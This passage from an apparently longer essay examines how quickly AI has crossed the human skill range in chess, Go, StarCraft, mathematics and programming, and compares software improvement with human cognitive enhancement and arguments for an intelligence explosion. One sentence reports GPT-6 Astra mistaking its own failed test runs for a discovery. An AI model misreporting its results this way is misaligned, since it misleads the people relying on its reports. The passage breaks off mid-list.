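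Bostrom makes a different comparison in his book *Superintelligence*. He suggests that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). That could be true even if machines needed 50 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. The prediction that machines will cross the human range quickly depends on that range being small compared with the distance below it, which machines have to cover first.

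It also needs a single scale for mice, people and machines, and steady progress along it. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) considers a scale on which a chimpanzee scores 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained four points a year would take 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. If the village idiot scored 98 and Einstein 100, the same climb would take six months.

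Nobody knows which scale is closer to the truth. Alexander tries the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee looks bigger as a ratio (five times, against three times from chimpanzee to human), but the step from chimpanzee to human looks bigger as a difference (5 points, against 2).

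The similarity of human brains doesn't settle how quickly machines will cross the human range either. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that share a design, though some can barely move because a part is broken. Fixing a broken fuel tank might take an afternoon. But someone whose homemade car has just caught up with the broken one might need two centuries to match the others, because the broken car, unlike the homemade one, already contains nearly all the design work. Similarly, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but AI has long been able to do as much as a dead person without being about to match the living.

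Grace's argument removes the main reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that they will cross it slowly. The best evidence is therefore how long machines have taken to cross it so far.

### Six skills, from three years to 49

AI Impacts looked for the year when a machine first performed at about a beginner's level and the year when one first matched the best people. The table shows six of its cases. The second column gives the time machines spent below the human range.

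| Skill | From first attempt to start | Start | End | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 1957, beginner | 2006, above every human rating | about 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 4 years | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the world champion | about 38 |
| Go | under 19 years | before 1987, beginner | 2017, beat the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | about 0 years | 1998, beginner | 2018, beat a strong professional | about 21 |
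| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | unknown | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, level with specialists | 20 |
| Labeling photographs (ImageNet) | over 14 years | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

Chess has the clearest measure, the Elo rating, which ranks players by their results against each other. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the start of the crossing at 1957, based on a chart by Moravec, who gave a program from that year about 800 points without citing a source. It puts the end at 2006, when a program called Rybka earned a rating of 2902. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is better overall.

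The starting date for Go is also uncertain. Early programs didn't play in tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on estimates from an experienced Go programmer and a Go wiki. It used AlphaGo's May 2017 win over Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, as the end date. That October, a newer version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games, so a machine was probably the best player in the world by the end of that year.

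The evidence for draughts is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956, which could reportedly beat novices. It ends with a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Chinook won the title because Tinsley, who had pancreatic cancer, withdrew after six draws.

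The start and end dates for StarCraft come from different versions of the game. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) starts its count in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs told Korzekwa that a program could beat a new player from the beginning. It ends the count in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0 at StarCraft II. The professional had finished about 13th in that year's main circuit, so this wasn't yet the top of the human range. Ten months later, DeepMind said AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

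The medical case covers only the top of the range. In Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, the first program, from 1996, caught 88.4% of cases, more than the specialists' average of 82%, but correctly cleared only 83.5% of patients without the disease, compared with the specialists' 95%. Johnson gives the crossing time as around ten years, although the dates are 20 years apart.

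Photograph labeling took by far the least time, partly because the researchers had to improvise a human range. The test gives a person or program five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) set the bottom of the range at 81%, the median score of five untrained people, and the top at 94.9%, the score of one trained person. A program scored 84.7% in 2012, and another scored 95.5% in 2015. Few people practice labeling photographs, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of training.

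Only the photographs fit Bostrom's picture of a long climb to the human range followed by a quick trip through it. In chess and StarCraft, machines started at about a beginner's level and then spent decades within the human range. Chess programs took 49 years to cross it. But Bostrom was right when he said in the same talk that the train "doesn't stop at humanville station". Chess programs did not slow down after passing the best people. They gained about 43 Elo points a year before 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020.

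### Competition mathematics and programming

Some crossings in the 2020s were much faster. In 2021, Hendrycks and his colleagues released MATH, a set of contest problems, and got a rough measure of human performance by giving 20 of the problems to a few university students. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best model at the time got about 7%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024. So models took a little over two years to go from the weakest student's level to above the medalist's.

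The Olympiad itself is harder. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 problems, enough for a silver medal, and 35 on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. A few students still got full marks in 2025.

Machines took about three and a half years to cross the human range in programming contests. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode placed around the middle of the field in contests on the website Codeforces. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest within the students' time limit, while the best student team solved 11.

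Progress then continued into research. In early 2025, a reader commenting on *10 year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3* guessed that models could do mathematical tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. If that length doubled every six months, models would reach 64-hour tasks in mid-2028. The reader thought this forecast was conservative for mathematics, and it was. By the fall of 2026, OpenAI had released hundreds of new mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt.

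The recent crossings aren't directly comparable with the old ones because they start from a higher level. University students and people who enter programming contests are already well above beginners. In chess, an average player has a rating of about 1500, and at 43 points a year, going from there to Carlsen's record would take 32 years instead of 49. Starting from a professional's 2200, it would take 16 years, which is still more than four times as long as programming contests took. The speedup therefore seems to be real, though smaller than in the raw figures.

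Another problem is that researchers can only time a crossing once it is over. Of the crossings that began in 2022, only those that took four years or less had finished by 2026, so one that will take 30 years isn't on anyone's list yet. Robots' ability to handle objects may be one of the slow ones. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites an older estimate that in 20 years, robots had covered less than 1% of the remaining distance to human level at grasping. Some games are also taking longer than others. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to nearly 100% within months, but GPT-6 Astra still wins far less often than the best human players at the hardest level of Slay the Spire.

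The time machines take to cross the human range appears to have fallen from decades to a few years in some skills where a computer can check the answers and companies are investing heavily. There is no comparable evidence yet for other skills.

### Why the older crossings took so long

One explanation is that people differ enormously in skills that take training. AI Impacts cites research laboratories where the most productive scientists produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and a round of the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in which a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that in many fields the typical practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. If so, a machine that matches the typical practitioner still has most of the human range ahead of it.

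Matthew Barnett argues in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* that these differences may come more from practice than from ability. Carlsen would easily beat him at chess, but Carlsen has played for hours a day since childhood and Barnett has hardly played at all. Barnett thinks people differ much less in how fast they learn, and he attributes many of the remaining differences to "broken parts", much as in Grace's yard of cars. This part of his argument is weaker, because he offers no measurements of learning speed and teachers see large differences in it. But if he is right, Yudkowsky's narrow range could describe learning ability, and AI Impacts' wide range could describe trained skill.

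In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from only the rules and passed the best existing program within hours. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* doesn't count this as a fast crossing of the human range, because earlier programs had reached a beginner's level decades before. Counting from those earlier programs is the right way to measure how much warning people had that machines would become good at chess. For a future system that can learn almost anything, the hours of training may be a better guide to how fast it will pick up its next skill. Fast learning can still depend on a huge amount of practice. AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to reach the level of the champion Lee Sedol, who had played only about 50,000.

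Alexander suggests that the human range is wide in chess because the human brain isn't built for it. He compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer locked so that it can run only Minecraft, where a calculator has to be built out of blocks and runs extremely slowly. Some people may be much better than others at getting their brains to do such unnatural work, while almost everyone is good at seeing. This would explain why machines took so long to reach the human range in photograph labeling and then crossed it so quickly. Alexander admits that driving is a counterexample. It relies on seeing and moving, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. They may have been far better than people at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, and far worse at others, such as coping with ice.

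The older projects also had much less computing power. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their computing power doubles. If it doubled every two years, the 49-year crossing included about 25 doublings, which would account for 750 to 1,500 of the roughly 2,100 points that programs gained. The rest had to come from better software. If computing power had doubled every six months, those 25 doublings would have taken about 12 years. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about that fast since 2010.

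The human range in contest mathematics is extremely wide, as the Putnam scores show, but machines crossed much of it in about two years. A wide range therefore doesn't guarantee a slow crossing. More computing power and better training methods probably explain most of the difference in speed between chess and mathematics, although nobody has separated their effects.

### From one skill to all of them

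To forecast a single skill, a forecaster can start with the most similar past case. A company that can check answers automatically and spend heavily on training should expect its model to go from competent to the best human level within a few years. Chess in 1957 is a poor comparison for that model, as contest mathematics is for nursing or management.

It is much harder to say how long AI will take to cross the human range in every skill. Suppose each skill takes three years to go from the typical adult's level to the best person's. AI would then match the best people at everything three years after it matched typical adults at everything, even if it reached the typical level in different skills at different times. But if the last skill to reach the typical adult's level then took 30 years to reach the best person's, the gap would be 30 years, however fast the others were. The gap depends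 most on the slowest skills, and researchers have no finished crossings of those to study.

Grace thought that combining many skills, each improving gradually at a different time, probably wouldn't make overall progress much faster. She also saw no clear reason why a general method should improve faster than narrow ones, but she gave an example of how it might. By her very rough calculation, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points to a person's chess rating. If AI gained that much each time its computing power doubled, seven doublings would cover the range from beginner to champion. The calculation combines several uncertain correlations, so it shows only that a fast crossing is possible.

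An intelligence explosion could also make the crossing fast, even if the human range is very wide. Bostrom gave this as one scenario in 2009, when he wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker" than reaching human level.

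## Why software can improve faster than human minds

Machines overtook people at chess while the range of human skill barely changed. If people improved as fast as machines, AI might never get far ahead of them. Some people hope that cognitive enhancement, such as genetic selection, drugs or brain implants, could let humans keep up.

The argument against this hope is that software is much easier to improve than a brain. A company can copy a program in minutes, run it on faster chips, change it and test the result. Even if each new model takes six months to build, the company can build 40 in 20 years. Someone who tries to improve the brain by selecting genes needs the same 20 years to see how one generation turns out.

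### What software can do that a brain can't

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) uses "digital mind" for any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI or an upload (a hypothetical software copy of a particular person's brain). *From AGI to ASI* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* list many of the same advantages that Sotala does.

One reason is speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, cites his estimates that computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can send each other signals about two million times faster. A computer doesn't necessarily think that much faster, because it may need far more steps than a brain to produce one thought. But Sotala points out that even a mind running only 10% faster than a person's would gain more than a month every year.

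Adding more processors is a less reliable way to gain speed, because some steps have to happen in order. Amdahl's law gives the speedup as 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n), where f is the share of the work that a program can split up and n is the number of processors. If f is 90%, then 1,000 processors make the program only 9.9 times faster, since the other 10% takes as long as before. Extra processors can still help by letting a program consider more options at once or tackle a bigger problem in the same time, while a brain can't add processors because it has to fit inside a skull.

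Software is also easy to copy. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become a productive worker. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years. Copying an AI requires only the hardware to run it on, and the copy has all the original's knowledge. *Digital Minds* quotes a 2022 prediction by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who also studies advanced AI, that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially "until limited by other constraints."

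Organization may be one of those constraints. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that millions of virtual researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own failed test runs for a discovery, and a thousand copies of it would probably have made the same mistake.

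People can't copy what they have learned into someone else's mind. A surgeon with 30 years of experience can teach a student, but the student still needs years of practice. AI systems can store a complete record of each copy's inputs and actions, and developers can train all the copies on it. Copies of the same model can also combine the changes that training makes to their internal settings. So far, developers have usually had to collect the data and train a new version, because models such as GPT-5 couldn't keep what they learned from one session to the next.

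Sotala expects digital minds to cooperate better too. In a large group of people, each member is tempted to let the others do the work, because everyone benefits whether or not they helped. Copies with exactly the same goals would have no such conflict, and might misunderstand each other less often. This advantage is more speculative than the others, because copies of a model given different instructions may pursue different goals.

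Perhaps the most important advantage is that people can edit software. Better algorithms can improve performance even more than better hardware does. Sotala cites a benchmark for planning factory production on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Editing could also remove boredom and fatigue, or add a new sense. One proposal is a "codic cortex" that would recognize when two different programs do the same thing, much as human vision recognizes a blue object as blue in different kinds of light.

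How much editing can achieve depends on how easy a mind is to understand. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and its developers know what only a small part of them do. They can't simply find the numbers responsible for poor judgment and correct them. But they can make many modified versions, test them and keep the best, which nobody can do with people. Sotala suggested this approach for minds that are hard to understand.

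Brains have some advantages over computers. *From AGI to ASI* notes that analog computing, which brains use, could in principle need less energy than digital computing. It also describes Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop deep, simple models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time. A machine without that limit might never need such models, and so might not learn to form them. People also need far less practice, as the comparison between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo showed. Software can still improve faster despite these advantages, but speed alone doesn't make a computer better than a brain.

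### Ten times more effective compute a year

*From AGI to ASI* estimates how fast the resources behind AI are growing, using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs only a third as much computing for the same result is as useful as having three times as many chips. The table compounds the paper's yearly estimates over ten years.

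| Factor | Growth each year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| Effective compute | 11.25 times, rounded down to 10 | 10 billion times, at 10 a year |

At that rate, for every copy of a model that can run today, there would be enough computing power in ten years to run more copies than there are people. The paper calls tenfold growth a conservative estimate and cites other work that estimates a gain of about sixfold a year from algorithms alone.

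Spending can't keep growing that fast for long. If companies spent $100 billion on hardware this year and 2.5 times more each year, in ten years they would be spending over $950 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. But even if spending didn't grow at all, the computing cost of a fixed workload, falling fourfold each year, would fall about a millionfold in ten years. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

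The price customers pay for a given level of AI performance has fallen faster still, by an average factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated this in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, using the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price of DNA sequencing, another famous case of falling costs, fell only about a quarter as fast.

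Estimates of this rate vary. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind that article, measures the 13-fold fall from 2023, but the evidence for earlier years is coarser. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a five- to tenfold fall a year, and cites earlier work that found a fall of about threefold a year on one mathematics test and about 25-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

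Readers of the article raised two good objections. AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut. The price of an answer also leaves out the cost of failed attempts and human checking, which probably falls much more slowly. A 13-fold fall in the price of a benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that useful work gets 13 times cheaper each year. The price drop also shows only how quickly existing abilities become cheap, not how quickly AI gains new ones.

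### Three IQ points a decade

For much of the 20th century, average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Three points is a small change, because the tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *SRG 4*, another post from the reading group, says the trend may be ending.

The suggested causes of rising IQ scores include better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. Gains from improvements like these tend to run out. One reader of the post estimated that falling lead levels added perhaps five IQ points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and early 1990s, but very little after that because there was hardly any lead left to remove. Bostrom didn't expect drugs to add much either.

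Genetic selection could go further. In in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory, and the parents can have the embryos' DNA tested before choosing one. A polygenic score adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic differences to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. The prediction is rough and siblings differ only within limits, which restricts how much choosing the best of a few embryos can raise the expected score.

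Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated that picking the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points on average. More realistic estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, puts the limit for common genetic differences at nine points and the gain from the best score available in 2016 at about three. Many IVF patients have only about five embryos, and some embryos don't survive storage or implantation. With such losses included, the expected gains in two groups of real patients were only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

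Predictions have improved since then. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 post by supporters of the technology, describes a company called Heliospect that offered to rank embryos by expected intelligence and other traits, and estimates the gain at about three to seven IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written by a skeptic, estimates that parents choosing among ten embryos could gain at most about six. The two sides disagree more about whether the effect matters than about its size. The first baby selected with polygenic scores for several traits was born in 2020, so nobody can yet check how such children do as adults.

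Even if embryo selection raised IQ by seven points, the gain would equal about 23 years of the Flynn effect, and only children whose parents used it would benefit. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the technology by itself would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. Larger effects could build up over several generations.

If each round of selection added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115. The real gain might be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variety that selection depends on, and nobody knows whether the scores would still predict anything so far outside the normal range. But Bostrom thought genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. At the normal pace of about 25 years per generation, ten rounds would take about 250 years.

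Iterated embryo selection would avoid most of that wait. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, select again and repeat. Only embryos from the last round would become children. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that all the rounds might take about a year in total. But nobody can yet do this reliably with human cells, the first attempts might cost millions of dollars, and the children might not much resemble their intended parents. The technology might also stay in the laboratory, as human cloning apparently has.

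EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* reports a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth using the technique. Even if that is right, the child wouldn't turn 25 until 2058. A reader of *SRG 4* adapted Good's intelligence explosion argument to people, suggesting that an "ultraintelligent person" could find ways to produce even better people, who could then do the same. Unlike with machines, each step would take a couple of decades, because every new researcher would have to grow up first.

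Brain implants would not require that wait, but so far they have mostly restored lost abilities. By 2014, they could relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, let paralyzed people control robot arms and help some people who couldn't speak to communicate. In 2023, two research teams in California each reported an implant that turned a paralyzed person's attempts to speak into text. The implants produced 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. In January 2024, Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant in a person, a paralyzed man who used it to move a computer cursor. These results are remarkable for the patients, but a healthy person can already do the same things faster by speaking or using a mouse.

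### Comparing IQ points with computing power

A gain of three IQ points a decade and a 10-billion-fold increase in effective compute have no common unit, so they don't show that software is improving billions of times faster than human minds. An IQ score shows where someone ranks among other people, so someone who scores 130 isn't 30% more intelligent than someone who scores 100. Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, not how good the system is.

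Chess allows a fairer comparison because people and programs have ratings on similar scales. Bobby Fischer's highest rating was 2785, in 1972, and Magnus Carlsen set the current record of 2882 in 2014. The human record rose by about 2.3 points a year over that period. Chess programs gained more than 40 points a year, so they improved nearly 20 times as fast as the best people, which is a big difference but far smaller than a factor of billions.

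More computing usually brings smaller and smaller gains. If computing power grows tenfold a year, it doubles a little over three times a year. At Grace's 30 to 60 points per doubling, a chess program's rating would rise by about 100 to 200 points a year, so its ability would grow in a straight line while computing power grew exponentially. *From AGI to ASI* says that AI's abilities in general may grow in a straight line, exponentially or somewhere in between.

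Even if machines improve linearly rather than exponentially, they can surpass people if people are hardly improving. This argument about enhancement is weaker for skills in which machines are also hardly improving. If an AI's judgment about which research questions matter stays below a good scientist's for decades, a slow rise in human ability might be enough to keep scientists ahead.

### If research gets harder

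Better algorithms come from research, and research may slow as people use up the easy discoveries. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances in science and technology and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much, in which case the total number of advances stayed about the same.

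Another reader had seen this happen in research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The Nobel Prize-winning work involved making some graphene, putting it on a surface and attaching a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking large, perfectly clean sheets of graphene and another material, attaching wires in exact places and then destroying the surface underneath.

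The readers disagreed about the cause. The one who had counted advances blamed the way science is organized. He said scientists can't read most of what others publish, so good work goes unnoticed. If he is right, AI might avoid the problem, since it can read far more than any person. But if the easy discoveries are running out, AI researchers would face the same difficulty as human ones. Lists of famous advances are also a doubtful measure of progress, because they may leave out the many smaller discoveries that a modern breakthrough depends on.

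*From AGI to ASI* describes research progress as depending on how fast effort grows compared with how fast problems get harder. If effort doubles each year while problems become three times as hard, progress slows down. It speeds up if effort triples while difficulty only doubles. Small differences between the two rates matter more over time, but they are hard to measure early on. AI that improves AI would add to the effort, but nobody knows by how much.

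Tenfold growth could therefore be a poor guide to the 2030s if research gets harder. That wouldn't necessarily help people keep up with software, though, because cognitive enhancement also depends on research. Iterated embryo selection still needs several breakthroughs in biology, and its experiments take much longer than most tests of software.

### People working with AI

People who can use AI as a tool don't have to match it with their brains alone. One reader of *SRG 4* argued that a team of people with better and better AI has "no upper limit to intelligence." He wrote that AI has serious weaknesses, but that a team doesn't have to be worse than a person at anything, because its human members can do what the AI does badly. Another reader answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

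Results from 2026 partly support the first reader. Levent Alpöge guided Claude for weeks on the way to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mollick got a much better literature course from Claude Fable 5.2 by pointing out what was wrong with each version. In both cases, the person contributed judgment that the AI lacked.

Teams of humans and AI may not keep their advantage over AI alone. Chess programs stopped benefiting from human advice around 2016. A person who overrules a better player usually makes the team worse. For a team to beat AI alone, its human members must know something the AI doesn't and recognize when they, rather than the AI, are wrong.

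Amdahl's law also limits the speed of teams of humans and AIs. Suppose a person needs ten days for a project, and an AI takes over everything except one day of choosing goals and checking results. However fast the AI becomes, the project will still take at least a day. An AI that could finish the whole project in an hour would be at least 24 times faster than the team. An employer might prefer the AI alone, even if the team's work was somewhat better.

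There are still good reasons to keep people in charge, since someone has to decide what the work is for, and people may want a person to be responsible for the result. But these reasons don't show that human minds are improving as fast as the software. If a team of people and software gets much better every year while the people stay the same, the improvement is coming from the software.

### Joining brains to software

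Implants might make people and software into a single system, instead of leaving people to read an AI's answers from a screen. *SRG 4* summarizes Bostrom's reasons for thinking that implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence:

- Brain surgery has serious health risks, which a patient with a severe illness may accept but a healthy person may not.
- People already have very good ways to get information in and out of their brains. The eyes, for example, take in far more than most people can think about.
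- The brain itself is probably the bottleneck. Someone with a search engine connected to their brain would still have to understand the results at the usual speed.

Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another also seems infeasible to Bostrom, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Brains have no equivalent of the shared file formats that let computers exchange documents.

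Better implants could weaken some of these objections. Surgery might become safer, and software might translate between one person's brain signals and another's. But implants would not remove the limit on how fast the brain itself can think. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, concludes that to match the speed and capacity of machines in the long run, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." People might replace their brains part by part, or scan them and run the result on a computer.

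An upload would have many of the advantages of software. It could run faster on better hardware, copy itself and restore a version saved before it got tired. Sotala expects uploads to be harder to improve than AI, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand and nobody designed the brain that way. If uploading ever works, some people may keep up with AI for a long time by becoming software, which is consistent with the argument that biological brains can't keep up.

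### Whether to enhance people first

Smarter people would probably build superintelligent machines sooner, since some of them would become AI researchers. Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* and adds that smarter people might succeed even if the task is too hard for people today. Cognitive enhancement could therefore shorten the time during which humans are the most intelligent beings.

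He still thinks it might be safer for enhancement to come first, because building a superintelligence and controlling it may require different kinds of work. Researchers can build AI largely by trial and error, and people of ordinary ability can make up for a lack of insight by running more experiments. Controlling a superintelligence may depend more on foresight, because a serious mistake could be impossible to correct. If so, enhancement would speed up work on control more than work on building AI, and people would be better prepared when superintelligence arrived. A smarter society might also be more likely to notice the danger in time.

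This is plausible, but it depends on control being less experimental than the rest of AI research. Much of the safety work on today's models is experimental, so the difference is smaller than it may have looked in 2014. A reader of *SRG 4* also pointed out that smarter people can come up with more dangerous ideas.

Timing is a bigger problem. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century. A child born through iterated embryo selection in 2033 would be only 17 by then. Unless AI takes much longer than those experts expect, only enhancements that work on adults could help in time, and so far those have done the least to make healthy people smarter.

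## Whether human-level AI comes before superintelligence

Suppose again that 100 tasks stand for everything people do with their minds, each with a lower mark for matching people and a higher mark for far exceeding them. If the definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence allow the same exceptions, superintelligence can't come first, because any system that passes a task's higher mark also passes its lower one. The open question is how long after human-level AI it will come, if the two don't arrive at the same moment.

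### How superintelligence could still come first

This reasoning fails if human-level AI has to meet a condition that superintelligence doesn't. The most obvious such condition is covering more tasks. Suppose human-level AI requires all 100 tasks and superintelligence only 90. In the earlier model with independent dates, machines match people at the 90th task about 6.2 years after the average date, and at the last task 12.5 years after it. If every task then takes machines four years to get from the lower mark to the higher one, superintelligence arrives 10.2 years after the average date, more than two years before human-level AI. If that takes ten years, superintelligence arrives almost four years after human-level AI.

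Conditions about price and learning can have the same effect. The table pairs four definitions of human-level AI with a definition of superintelligence.

| Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Possible order |
|---|---|---|
| *From AGI to ASI*: matches the median person on most cognitive tasks | Same paper: beats large groups of experts at virtually all tasks | Human-level first, or both together |
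| HLMI: does every task better and more cheaply than workers | Bostrom (1998): much smarter than the best people in practically every field | Either, because a superintelligence could fail at a few tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute: costs at most five times as much as human labor | Bostrom (1998) | Either, because a superintelligence could cost too much |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as a person | Bostrom (1998) | Either, because a superintelligence could need more practice than people do |

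A forecast of whether human-level AI comes before superintelligence should define both using the same tasks, exceptions and cost limit. Human-level AI then can't come after superintelligence, and most disagreements about the order are about how much time separates them. Some writers expect a period when machines are roughly as capable as people, followed by a slow or fast rise in capability. Others expect no such period, or think that many limited systems will produce superhuman results before any single system is general.

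### The argument for a rise past human level

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design even better ones. His argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than people, so it doesn't show how long human-level AI would take to reach that level. Good separately guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one.

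Chalmers fills this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as a person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues for three premises:

1. **There will be AI before long.** Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too.
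2. **AI+ will come soon after AI.** Chalmers expects people to build AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can improve to get a more intelligent result. Machine learning seems to be extendible. Having children isn't, because it produces human-level minds but people can't get smarter ones just by getting better at it.
3. **AI++ will come soon after AI+.** An AI+ would be better than people at designing AI, so it could design something more intelligent than itself. Its successor could do the same.

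Each premise has an exception for what Chalmers calls "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His argument therefore supports the claim that human-level AI comes before superintelligence, but not that superintelligence follows quickly, because the argument could succeed even if the gap were decades.

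The third premise is the most doubtful. It assumes that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that intelligence can be measured on a numerical scale, that the first system is at human level, and that it takes six months to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent. The table shows three ways this could continue.

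| Later generations | Result |
|---|---|
| Each gains 10% and takes six months | 100 times human level in about 24 years |
| Each gains 10%, and each system works 10% faster than the one before | 100 times human level in about five and a half years |
| Each gains half as much as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) | Never more than about 21% above human level |

In all three cases, every machine designs a better one, as Good expected. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how large the improvements are and how long they take.

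The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that very fast growth in machine intelligence is unlikely to last. He thinks a claim of long, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs unusually strong evidence. He also argues that growth should slow because good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and chips and energy have physical limits. Huge increases in computing power have also tended to bring much smaller increases in what computers can do.

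These objections are stronger against an explosion that continues for many generations than against superintelligence, which might need only a few rounds of improvement or might come from a long, steady rise. *From AGI to ASI* cites Thorstad when it calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so in theory the quantity becomes infinite on a particular date. The paper predicts that real growth will flatten into an S-shaped curve long before that. Nobody knows whether the curve would flatten just above human level or far beyond it.

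The paper also partly answers the point about ideas. It cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI could do this research, a company might get 18 times as many researchers within hours or weeks by assigning more chips to it. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many copies of the AI after about 15 months. But extra researchers can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner or build a chip factory overnight, so Thorstad's point about slow steps still applies.

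### Four routes and seven obstacles

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one could help with the others.

- **Scaling.** Developers keep adding computing power and data and building larger models. It isn't clear how much ability this would add. More computing allows more searching, but even chess programs become strong mainly by searching well, because there are far too many possible games to check.
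- **New methods.** Researchers find a different way to build or train AI, as they did before the current generation of language models. Such breakthroughs are almost impossible to forecast.
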